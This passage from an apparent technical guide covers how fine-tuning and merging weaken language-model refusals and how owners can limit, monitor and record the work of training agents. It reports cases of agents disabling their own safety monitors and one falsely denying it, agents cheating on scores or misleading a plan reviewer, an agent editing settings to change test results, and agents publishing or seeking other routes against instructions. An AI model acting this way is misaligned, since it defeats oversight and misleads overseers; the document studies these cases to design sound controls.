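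Merging can also preserve one safety behaviour and severely damage another. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, combined two versions of Gemma-3-1B, one trained to refuse disguised harmful requests and one to grade how harmful a medical request is. The merged models still refused 81–85% of the disguised requests, so a test that counted only refusals would have missed the damage to grading. Their grading accuracy was at most 12.9%, compared with 77.0% for the model trained to grade. The refusal training had changed the weights in each layer four to five times as much as the grading training had, so it dominated the merge.

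A merged model also keeps weaknesses of the model it started from. Qwen's maths merges looked safe on plain requests, but a set of public attack prompts succeeded against them 66–76% of the time, compared with 22–24% for Llama's. The same prompts succeeded against Gemma-2-9B 64% of the time before merging and 60% after, so the merge didn't cause that weakness.

### Merging back towards the reference model

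Merging can also undo some of the damage from fine-tuning. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, averaged a fine-tuned model with the safety-trained model it came from. This is the earlier merging formula with one fine-tuned model and λ between 0 and 1.

After LoRA training on medical conversations, Llama-3-8B-Instruct carried out 38.9% of the harmful requests in Qi's benchmark, up from 1.2%. Merging reduced this to 4.1% without lowering the medical score. It also reduced the rate from 14.8% to 6.4% after training on reasoning, and from 11.7% to 4.3% after training on code, again without lowering task scores.

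With LoRA, this average is the same as multiplying the finished adapter by λ, because both models have the same original weights. At λ = 0.5, the model gets half of the update BA.

A larger λ improved the medical score but also raised the attack success rate. Farn and colleagues found the best balance at a λ of around 0.5 to 0.6. However, the other model in the average has to be safety-trained. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged chat models with their pretrained versions, which had no safety training, and the merged models scored worse on a toxicity test.

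### Choosing among 20 runs

Suppose an agent tries each of four learning rates with one to five passes over the training data, making 20 runs. Each cell in the invented results below gives the task accuracy and then the refusal rate on 400 harmful requests, both in percent. The reference model refuses 98% of these requests.

| Learning rate | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes | 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
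| 0.00001 | 61 / 97 | 64 / 97 | 66 / 96 | 67 / 96 | 68 / 95 |
| 0.00002 | 65 / 96 | 68 / 95 | 70 / 94 | 71 / 93 | 71 / 91 |
| 0.00005 | 69 / 93 | 72 / 90 | 74 / 85 | 75 / 80 | 74 / 76 |
| 0.0001 | 71 / 86 | 74 / 77 | 76 / 68 | 75 / 61 | 73 / 55 |

If s(r) is the task score of run r and q(r) its refusal rate, an agent could follow either of two rules:

- Task score alone: choose the run with the highest s(r).
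- Task score with a minimum: choose the run with the highest s(r) among those with q(r) ≥ 90%.

The first rule picks the model with 76% accuracy, which fails to refuse 128 of the 400 harmful requests. The second picks the model with 72% accuracy, which fails to refuse 40, so its refusal rate is 22 percentage points higher.

The two rules lead to different choices only when the top-scoring run misses the minimum, and Kim's experiments include an example of each case. On Dolly, the best-tuned model beat the ordinary one on both MT-Bench and safety, so either rule would choose it. On Alpaca, the best-tuned model had less than half the ordinary model's attack success rate but scored 4.67 on MT-Bench against 4.98. An agent choosing between them by task score would take the less safe model.

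A minimum refusal rate also needs a margin for sampling error. With 400 requests, a measured refusal rate of 90% has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/400), or 1.5 points, so the true rate could well be 88%. If the owner wants 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90%, the choice becomes the run with 71% accuracy and 93% refusals, which lowers accuracy by only one more point.

Adding refusals to the task score as a weighted bonus is less strict, because a large enough gain on the task can offset any loss of safety. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) makes a similar case about training. It proposes limiting how often a model becomes less safe, arguing that an average can hide serious losses on a few requests.

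Some merging methods select models by task score. Greedy Soup, for example, adds a specialist model only if the merged model's held-out score improves. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) combined five specialist versions of Qwen 3.5, one of them trained for safety. The 4-billion-weight model merged with Greedy Soup refused 23.0% of harmful requests, compared with 53.5% for the one merged with TIES, which removes small and conflicting changes.

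Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that Greedy Soup may have left out the safety specialist because including it lowered accuracy. But plain averaging always includes that specialist and still reached only 25.5%, so selection may explain little of Greedy Soup's result.

### Training that protects old behaviour

The simplest protection is to mix examples of proper refusals into the new training data. Continual learning, the study of how to teach a network new tasks without erasing old ones, offers more elaborate methods. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) compared six of these methods, treating safety as the old task. Four of its six authors had also worked on Kim's study.

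They started with the pretrained Llama-2-7B, not the chat version, and gave it safety training on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests. They then used LoRA to train it on school maths, film-review sentiment or Python programming. Two of the methods restrict changes without storing any safety examples:

- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds the penalty Σ(λ/2)Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ,safe)² to the loss. Fᵢ estimates how important weight i is to the safety training.
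- Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises changes in the model's internal response to the new examples.

Three others keep a small store of safety examples, equal to 5% of the new data:

- Dark experience replay (DER) also stores the safe model's raw scores z for the next token and penalises any departure from them by adding λ‖f(x) − z‖² to the loss, where f(x) are the current scores.
- Refresh learning replays the stored examples and adds a brief unlearning step before each update.
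- A-GEM compares each step with the gradient of the safety loss and removes the part that conflicts with it.

The last method, MagMax, merges the models after training, keeping the largest change to each weight. The table gives attack success rate followed by task score, in percent.

| Method | Maths | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
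| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| LwF | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| MagMax | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |

All three methods that used stored examples kept the attack success rate below 2%. DER lowered task scores by one to three points. On code, the difference from ordinary fine-tuning is about three problems out of 164 and could be due to chance.

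Alssum and colleagues then replaced 10% of the new data with harmful examples. Ordinary fine-tuning led to attack success rates between 77% and 87%, while DER kept them between 1.7% and 5.9%. Mixing in safety examples did nearly as well, at 5.8% to 7.2%, and matched or slightly beat DER on the tasks. Lisa, another defence that uses safety data, had rates of 1.2% to 6.6%. A-GEM's rates rose to between 6.8% and 16.6%. With 20% harmful data, LwF failed, with a rate of 55.6% on maths. DER's rate reached only 4.8% even with 30% harmful data.

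DER made models safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous. After training on the data with 10% harmful examples, DER models refused 9% to 16% of these requests, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Lisa models refused up to 23.5%, and LwF models no more than 3%. A customer-service model that turns away one harmless question in seven may be unacceptable even if its attack success rate is very low.

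DER didn't need much data to protect the model. Cutting the store from 250 examples to 50 raised the attack success rate with DER on maths from 2.3% to 3.5%. DER also reduced the attack success rate from 83.7% to 7.1% on Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma-2B.

The study's main weakness is that the safety behaviour came from 10,000 examples that Alssum and colleagues had chosen themselves, and the stored examples came from the same data. A company that adapts an open model rarely has the developer's safety data. The company could put together a set of harmful requests of its own and record the reference model's answers, but the study doesn't show how well that would protect safety behaviour on other subjects.

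These methods may also be unnecessary for some jobs. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) found that after training on harmless data, Lisa had a slightly higher attack success rate than plain LoRA (17% vs. 13%). Lisa was safer only when the data contained harmful examples.

### Projection methods

A-GEM's correction is the simplest kind of projection. If g is the new task's gradient and s the safety gradient, it leaves g alone when g·s is zero or positive. Otherwise it uses

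g' = g − (g·s / ‖s‖²)s

In the toy model from the previous section, the first step has g = (2, 0) and s = (0, −1). Their product is zero, so A-GEM leaves the step unchanged despite the damage from curvature. At the second step, s is (−2, −1) and the product is −4. A-GEM changes the step to (0.4, −0.8), and the safety loss rises by less than 0.001 instead of 0.06. This kind of projection limits the damage but can't guarantee to prevent it entirely.

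Safe LoRA works on the finished adapter. According to *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024), it projects the updates of selected layers onto a safety-aligned subspace:

ΔW' = PΔW

The matrix P comes from the difference between a safety-trained model and a version without that training. Because the method needs no safety examples and no further training, an agent could easily add it to any LoRA job. In Alssum's test with 10% harmful data, the method hardly reduced task scores, but attack success rates remained at 24.4% on maths, 35.5% on code and 72.4% on sentiment.

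SaLoRA, a related method, seems better suited to harmless data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that SaLoRA raised a small Llama model's refusal rate from 82% to 99%. Plain LoRA also raised the rate, to 95%, so there was no safety loss for SaLoRA to prevent in that test.

Ma and colleagues remove the part of an update that lies in their safety subspace, which is almost the opposite of what Safe LoRA does. This brought Qwen's attack success rate after the uncensored merge from 46% back to 18%, with no loss in maths performance. But it did little to repair damage from other sources. When they merged in a model uncensored by a different kind of training, the rate only fell from 47% to 45%. Ponkshe's doubts about a separate safety subspace apply to all these methods.

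### Agents that repair models

An agent can also train a model to remove a fault. The agent in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) starts from a single example of bad behaviour. It writes more requests that might trigger the same behaviour, along with harmless ones that look similar, then trains a LoRA adapter on a mixture of these and ordinary data.

A3 adjusts the hyperparameters and the mixture over 30 rounds. It aims for a failure rate below 5% on the target behaviour and a loss of at most one point on general tests, with as few false alarms as possible. This is selection with a minimum, as in the second rule above.

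On Qwen-2.5-7B, A3 reduced sycophancy, the habit of giving way to a user's mistaken opinion, from 68.0% to 42.0% on an outside test. A political neutrality score rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. A3 also improved resistance to prompts that combine several attacks, but only on tests that A3 had generated. Scores on a demanding knowledge test fell by half a point.

Llama-3.1-8B was harder to repair. The agent had to make ordinary data 85% of the training mixture to preserve the model's general abilities, and the sycophancy failure rate fell by only a little over two points. When Zhang and colleagues reused Qwen's settings for a comparison run, Llama's knowledge score dropped from 46% to 12%. An agent could easily make the same mistake by copying settings from one model to another.

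Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents more freedom. Teams of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods for ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

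closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would score 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores across three to five tests, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement. A separate program rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability.

The best methods reduced all ten faults on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the best proposals from 28 safety researchers on the seven faults those proposals covered. This comparison favours the agents, because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas.

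In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data to address all ten faults at once in an early checkpoint of the stronger Opus 4.8. About 2,400 examples brought the checkpoint's alignment score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. The checkpoint had already received some alignment training, and the score covers only the ten faults.

Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied the test format into their training data or tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the flagged attempts became a reported result.

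Both projects repaired faults that someone had already identified and could measure. Neither started with a model that had lost its refusals through benign fine-tuning, so their success rate on that kind of repair is unknown. Repairing one fault can worsen another. Chen's agents had to guard against this when they worked on ten faults at once, but A3's targets don't include a check on other safety behaviours.

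*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the further risk that automated safety work could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Chen's hidden tests reduce that risk for the ten faults they measure, but an agent has no score to improve for faults that nobody has thought to test.

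## What should a training agent be allowed to do?

A training agent can have plenty of freedom to experiment, as long as it can't approve or deploy its own models. If a fine-tuning run goes wrong, the owner usually loses a few dollars and deletes the checkpoint. But a model that has answered customers for a week may already have done harm, and nobody can recall one that strangers have downloaded.

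The owner can split the job into separate permissions and decide whether to grant each one. Irregular's agent had both training tools and a way to deploy the result, and it needed both to replace the shared model.

### Eight powers

The table shows a reasonable division for a company that adapts open models. A lab that trains its own leading models would probably want tighter limits, especially on copying weights.

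| Power | May the agent use it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read data | Within a limit: datasets the owner has cleared for this job | Private details can end up in the weights |
| Start a job | Within a limit: approved starting models, on isolated machines | The owner can discard a bad run, but only if it touched nothing else |
| Spend compute | Within a limit: a fixed budget | Agents retry often, and many cheap runs add up |
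| Write a checkpoint | Alone, in its own storage, never over an existing version | The agent has to save its work, but overwriting the reference model would make later comparisons meaningless |
| Change tests or monitors | Only after approval | The agent could otherwise raise its score or hide damage without improving the model |
| Mark a model as approved | Only after approval, with someone else making the entry | The agent would be judging its own work |
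| Put a model into service | Alone on a private test server, only after approval for real users | Every application that shares the model changes at once |
| Publish a model | Only after approval | Other people's copies are out of the owner's reach |

The permission to write checkpoints should also cover merging models, because an agent that can read two models and save a third can merge them even if the owner has blocked all new jobs.

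Publishing needs its own row because agents can follow instructions they find in the material they work with. IT Brief New Zealand describes an OpenAI model that found an improvement while working on a public training benchmark. OpenAI had told it to report results only in Slack, a workplace chat program. The model instead followed the benchmark's public instructions and opened a pull request, a publicly visible proposal to change the project's code. An agent that can write only to private storage can't publish a model by the same mistake.

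### Enforcing limits outside the prompt

Writing these limits into an agent's prompt does not enforce them, as the broken rules in PostTrainBench showed. An agent's refusals are not an access control either. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a report by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the research organisation GovAI, describes a coding agent that helped undo a safety measure in a biology model without refusing or questioning the purpose.

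*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) recommends giving agents clear instructions about the scope of their task, and designing security controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. This voluntary advice comes from three US agencies: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. They wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Despite the title, they describe an agent as a generative model with software that lets it act towards a goal, which fits today's coding agents.

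**Separate identities.** Many people let an agent work under their own account. The agent can then do whatever they can, and the logs don't show whether the person or the agent took an action. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* argues that each agent needs its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. A training job also needs its own identity, because the agent writes the code that runs inside the job and can therefore use any permission the job has.

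Anyone who obtains an ordinary API key can use it, and NIST warns that people often leave keys in configuration files and logs. **Short-lived, narrow credentials** are safer because they expire quickly, work with only one service and permit only certain actions. A Hugging Face job has to upload the model before its machine disappears, so it could use a token that lasts as long as the job and can write only to one private folder. Expiry alone isn't enough, since the agent that misused its key in PostTrainBench did so during the run. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting such tokens from misuse.

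**Spending caps.** The system that starts jobs should reject a new one unless

money spent + most that running jobs can still cost + most that the new job can cost ≤ budget

Suppose the budget is $20, the agent has spent $12, and a running job could cost another $3. A new job with a limit of four hours at $0.75 an hour could also cost $3. That brings the possible total to $18, so the job may start. Another job like it would bring the total to $21, so the system rejects it. If the system counted only money already spent, an agent could start ten jobs at once and go far over the budget.

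A spending cap protects the owner's money but does little to protect the model, because even a very cheap run can remove most of the model's refusals, as Qi's attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

**Read-only evaluation.** The official tests should run on a separate machine that accepts a checkpoint and returns the results. The agent can write extra tests for its own use, but they shouldn't count towards approval. Even if the test files are read-only, an agent can change how a test runs by editing the settings stored with the model, as Gemini 3 Pro did in PostTrainBench. The testing machine should use its own copy of those settings.

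**Isolated storage and a registry.** A model registry is the store that holds model versions and records which of them are approved for use. The agent can submit a checkpoint to it, but its credentials don't allow it to change the approval status. The software that serves models to users then follows a simple rule:

load model m only if hash(m) is on the approved list

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one weight produces a different hash. If approval were tied only to a name, the agent could get a model approved as "support-v7" and later save different weights under the same name. The rule also fails if the agent has administrator access to the serving machine, since it could then load a model without checking the registry.

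NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend machines that are used once and then discarded, and network access limited to a list of permitted addresses. They single out channels through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. A training job often has such a channel by design, because it has to upload its result.

None of this official guidance is a finished standard for training agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project to demonstrate agent identity controls with commercially available products. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* lists software pipelines among the project's possible uses, including ones where agents automate testing and release. Training agents do similar work, but a harmless-looking update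 to a model can remove its refusals, a risk that ordinary software pipelines don't have to handle.

### Keeping agents away from their monitors

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened safety monitoring during ordinary coding work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told the user it had not removed the monitor. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

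OpenAI says this could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation. The cause matters a great deal for how OpenAI trains its models but less for permissions, because an agent can't disable a monitor without write access to it, whatever the agent's reason.

The monitor for a training job can run on the host system, outside the code the agent writes. The host records which data the job reads and where the job sends files, and stops the job if the recording stops. Having the host check that the monitor is running is also better than asking the agent, given the false denial in OpenAI's second case.

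Even a working monitor may react too late. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that the company's system can miss problems and recommends keeping human approval for consequential actions. The system checks actions after the fact, so an agent may have finished one before the alert arrives, and stopping the agent doesn't undo it. That delay may not matter much for a training run, but it could let an agent publish a model before anyone can stop it.

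### A command line, a structured interface or an approved plan?

The simplest way to let an agent train models is to give it a command line on a machine with a GPU, where it can write and run any program. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin et al., 2026) compares this with a structured interface that has set procedures for data, training, evaluation, and planning and logging. With this interface, the agent must check its data for corrupted examples, duplicates and leaked test questions before training. It then trains with one existing program, LlamaFactory, and may not switch to another when something fails.

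The structured interface improved the agents' results. On PostTrainBench, GPT-5.4 in Codex averaged 23.2% with the command line alone and 26.9% with the interface. DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode improved from 12.1% to 19.6%. However, GPT-5.4's score fell by a point on one of the four base models, Gemma-3-4B.

Yu and colleagues then removed one part of the interface at a time and repeated the tasks for Qwen3-4B. All figures are percentages.

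| Interface | Score | Training commands that failed | Evaluation commands that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 32.6 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Without data procedures | 29.1 | 12.7 | 7.0 |
| Without training procedures | 20.2 | 6.7 | 12.0 |
| Without evaluation procedures | 24.0 | 6.6 | 22.8 |
| Without planning and logging | 24.1 | 3.2 | 19.6 |

The command line alone scored 26.7% on these tasks, higher than three of the four incomplete versions. Either the parts depend on one another or the scores vary a lot between runs, so the table is a poor guide to how much each part contributes.

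The failed evaluations are more relevant to oversight. Yu and colleagues suggest that without the training procedures, agents save models in less consistent places, and later evaluation commands may not refer to the right model. A safety test run on the wrong checkpoint does not measure the model that users will get.

AutoTrainess measures task scores and failed commands, not safety. Its supervised fine-tuning procedure makes a risky choice standard by always training all the weights, which did far more damage than LoRA in Guo's comparison on 100 examples. Its rules also seem to be mainly guidance, since the agent still runs inside Codex or OpenCode and could probably use other commands. To enforce them, the owner would have to keep the weights and credentials on a separate system that accepts only the permitted requests.

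Fireworks AI does enforce its limits on its own servers. A coding agent that uses the service should have a service account, meaning an account for software and not a person. Its permissions are

effective permissions = user's role ∩ Fireworks AI's list

The symbol ∩ means the agent can do only what both allow. The list has about 80 operations, and the server rejects anything else, however the agent words the request. None of the operations delete or cancel anything, so a confused agent can't delete the reference model.

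However, the same list lets the agent create tests, start training and deploy models, three powers that the table of eight keeps separate. The ban on deletion makes it easier to recover from a bad deployment, but it doesn't protect anyone who uses the bad model in the meantime. Fireworks AI can also add to the list when it updates its system, without any change to the customer's account, so a company's earlier review of the agent's permissions may be out of date.

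The approval step is weaker when another agent operates the service. In the web dashboard, a person sees the plan and cost estimate and clicks to approve them. When Claude Code or Codex operates the service for the user, it passes the approval question on and sends back the answer with its own key. The documentation requires the agent to confirm with the user first, but describes no way for the server to check that it did.

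The key also permits starting training jobs directly, and Fireworks AI's two other training services have no approval step. A company that relies on this approval should have a person give it in the dashboard. It could also train models in a different Fireworks AI account from the one that serves its customers, because the agent can't write to other accounts.

### Do people still read approval requests?

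Many researchers would object that approvals slow their work and soon become automatic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives good evidence for the second complaint, reporting that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This doesn't prove that users are careless, since most requests are probably for safe commands that a careful reviewer would also approve.

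A better measure is how often people stop a dangerous command. Hyrax, a website for developers, reports that testers in Anthropic's study blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because even fresh reviewers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands. Part of the problem may be that requests don't show reviewers enough to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script to run. A request to run `train.py` is just as uninformative, since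 the script could train a small adapter or upload the company's weights.

Anthropic's classifier, a model that decides whether a command is safe, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline during a session. But Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the classifier had a miss rate of 81% in a test on 128 ambiguous cases. The two results are compatible if the classifier is good at spotting obvious danger but bad at judging what the user has authorised. Whether an agent should retrain a shared model in response to a bug report clearly depends on what the user has authorised.

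People who stop approving each step may still be watching. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting works when a programmer is at the keyboard, but it is less likely to help with a training job that finishes overnight.

### Fewer approvals at more important steps

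Requiring approval for every action would slow research. The PostTrainBench run that taught Gemma-3-4B to write Python took 104 turns. If each turn had needed a 30-second approval, the reviewer would have spent 52 minutes on the run, and the agent would have had to wait whenever the reviewer was away. Under the division in the first table, a run that stays within its data and budget limits needs no approval until someone wants to use the model.

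Anthropic says business customers who use automatic review submit about 25% more code changes. These customers chose the feature and may have been more productive anyway, so the figure is only weak evidence of how much constant approval requests slow work. Waiting for a decision at the end of a run wastes fewer resources than waiting during it. A Fireworks AI session can pause for days without using compute, and a finished checkpoint can sit in storage while the agent works on something else.

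People may also pay more attention to larger decisions. Hyrax reports that, by Anthropic's figures, users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people read plans before answering. It doesn't show that they would catch an unsafe model, because some of the rejections probably reflect taste rather than danger.

NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce consent fatigue, the habit of approving requests without thinking. But an owner who approves a plan still can't know how the finished model will behave.

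*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested a design that ties each approval to the specific effects of an action. Agents completed all 97 harmless tasks with an average of 0.75 approval requests per task. The approvers were simulated, so the test doesn't show how carefully real people would read these requests. The study also found that reducing the number of requests helps only if the important ones remain.

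A useful approval request for a retrained model would describe what is about to change. It might read: "Replace the model behind customer support and two coding agents. The new model refuses 91% of harmful test requests and the current one refuses 98%. The current version will remain available." The approval would cover only that checkpoint, identified by its hash, on those three systems. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, similarly proposes showing whether an action is recoverable and asking for extra confirmation when it isn't.

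According to the same study, agents are designed to look for another route after a user denies a request. An agent that isn't allowed to deploy a model could edit the application's settings to use the private test server, where the new model is already running. The owner can block this by having the test server accept connections only from the testing machine.

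## What has to be recorded about each training run?

The record of a training run should let someone who wasn't involved work out, months later, why a model became less safe. Suppose a company's support chatbot starts helping people commit invoice fraud. An investigator would need to know which run caused the change, who or what authorised that run, what went into the model, and which services and later models inherited the fault.

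| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Which run caused it? | Run number, times, hash of every parent checkpoint, hash of the output, every test result including failures |
| Who or what authorised it? | The agent's identity and model version, the person it worked for, the instruction, the agent's tool calls, each approval |
| What went into the model? | A list of data files with their hashes and sources, code version, settings, random seed |
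| Where did the fault spread? | Services that loaded the output, later runs that used it as a parent |

The first and third rows make up most of what engineers call a lineage record, which shows the parent models, data, code and settings that produced a checkpoint. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a similar list that adds the software environment and the type of processor but leaves out the agent's identity, approvals and failed runs.

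The parent's hash matters even within a single job. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), the security engineer Mihai Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training by tampering with a saved checkpoint, from which the job later restarted. A platform that had recorded the checkpoint's hash could have blocked the restart.

The record needs separate entries for instructions and approvals. Irregular's agent was told to fix wrong answers but had no approval to replace a shared model, and an investigator can see that difference only if the record contains both fields. Recording the random seed, the number that fixes choices such as the order of the examples, helps someone repeat the run, although different hardware or software can still change the result slightly.

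The platform that runs the job should write the record, because an agent's own account can be wrong. In Hugging Face's Codex example, the plan and the launched job had different learning rates. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for documenting how software was built, has a similar rule. Values set by the build platform are trusted, but values supplied by the user, which in a training job is the agent, must be checked by others.

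### An example record

The invented record below describes a merge of two fine-tuned models. The hashes are shortened.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | 231, merge, completed 3 November 2026, 14:09 |
| Parent 1 | support-v7, hash 91c4…e07a, λ = 0.5 |
| Parent 2 | billing-v3, hash 5d20…b318, λ = 0.5 |
| Data | None new; parents' data listed under runs 212 and 198 |
| Code | merge.py, version 4be17c2, hash a6f3…10dd |
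| Settings | Plain average, 16-bit weights |
| Random seed | None, because averaging involves no random choices |
| Agent | training-agent-02, running Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Working for | Head of customer support |
| Instruction | "Make one model that can answer both support and billing questions." |
| Tool calls | 38, in transcript with hash c81b…472e |
| Earlier attempts | Runs 226–230, refusal rates 86–89%, all below the 90% minimum |
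| Tests of this output | Task accuracy 84%; refused 364 of 400 harmful requests (91%) |
| Approval | Safety reviewer, 4 November, for hash 07ea…93f5 in customer support only |
| Output | support-v8, hash 07ea…93f5 |

Because the two λ values add up to 1, the common starting model cancels out of the merging formula. If they were 0.6 and 0.3, the starting model would make up the remaining tenth of the result, and the record would have to include its hash too.

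The record doesn't list support-v8's descendants, because none existed when the run ended. The company can find them later by searching for records that list 07ea…93f5 as a parent. It can find the affected services the same way if the serving software logs the hash of each model it loads.

### Hashes, signatures and append-only logs

SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. To cover a whole run, the platform can hash each part and then hash the results together:

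root = H(H(data), H(code), H(settings), H(weights))

Changing one training example changes H(data) and therefore the root. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes systems built this way and reports a shift from ordinary, editable logs to these systems. A matching hash proves that the investigator has the same files that the platform hashed. It doesn't prove who made them, and someone who can edit a file and its stored hash can replace both.

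A digital signature ties the hashes to a signer, who has a private key and publishes a matching public one. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works for models. A program hashes every file in the model, lists the hashes, and signs the list with the private key. The recipient's program checks the signature with the public key, hashes the files again, and compares the results with the list.

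A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these files. If the training agent has the key, the agent could be the signer, so the platform should keep the key out of its reach. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training job receives a certificate that is tied to the identity of the job or developer and lasts just long enough to sign one model.

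Someone could still delete a signed record. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which runs the model-signing project, met this problem when it considered putting each signed statement on its own line of a file, because anyone could remove a line. An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. In a simple version, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

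If someone alters entry 40, h₄₀ changes, and so does every hash after it. An auditor who copied h₁₀₀ last week can recompute it from the log today. If the two values match, nobody has changed, removed or reordered the first 100 entries since then. The auditor has to keep the copy somewhere the log's operator can't edit, because the operator could otherwise rebuild the chain and replace the copy to match.

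The platform should block each training job until it has a log entry, because people reviewing the log can't see a run that nobody entered. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends logging hashes of the training data before training begins, which prevents anyone from changing the record of the data afterwards.

These methods establish where a model came from and whether anyone has altered it, but not whether it is safe. A model that no longer refuses any request can still have a valid signature and a complete record. Tan and colleagues also note that integrity checks can't rule out a backdoor, which is a harmful behaviour that only a particular input triggers.

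### Current standards

Existing standards cover files and their origins better than the decisions behind them. OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025 and version 1.1 that autumn. In July 2026, Maruseac said version 1.2 would follow soon. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle's software signs models when users upload them.

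Each signature file can currently hold only one kind of statement. A model that has gone through many changes could therefore need dozens of separate files. OpenSSF plans to combine them in version 2, so that one file could record that model B is a quantized copy of model A and also include B's test scores.

Version 1.2 of SLSA adds rules for protecting source code to its existing rules for builds. The SLSA build record has fields for inputs and their hashes, parameters, the platform, a run identifier, times, logs and outputs. A company could use this record for training jobs and add fields for the agent and the approvals. However, SLSA does not cover the quality of the code and offers little protection against a producer who intends harm.

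In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum contents for an AI system's bill of materials, a list of the system's components. These include hashes of models and datasets, the model's lineage, its training methods and the sensitivity of its data. None of the elements covers who approved a training run or how many runs failed. The group also considered an element for how autonomously a system makes decisions, but left it out.

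CycloneDX, a widely used format for such lists, comes closer to a full training record. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* explains how to list a model's ancestors, any known descendants, and the steps, inputs and outputs of its training. The guide names fine-tuning, quantization, format conversion, pruning and adapters as ways to derive one model from another. It doesn't mention merging among these methods, although the list of ancestors can include two parents.

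### What a public registry records

The Hugging Face Hub doesn't require uploaders to name a model's parents. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes an field for one parent, or several for a merge. Many training libraries add some metadata automatically, and the Hub tries to infer whether the new model is an adapter, merge, quantized copy or fine-tune. But the person or agent uploading the model can edit what the card says about its origin.

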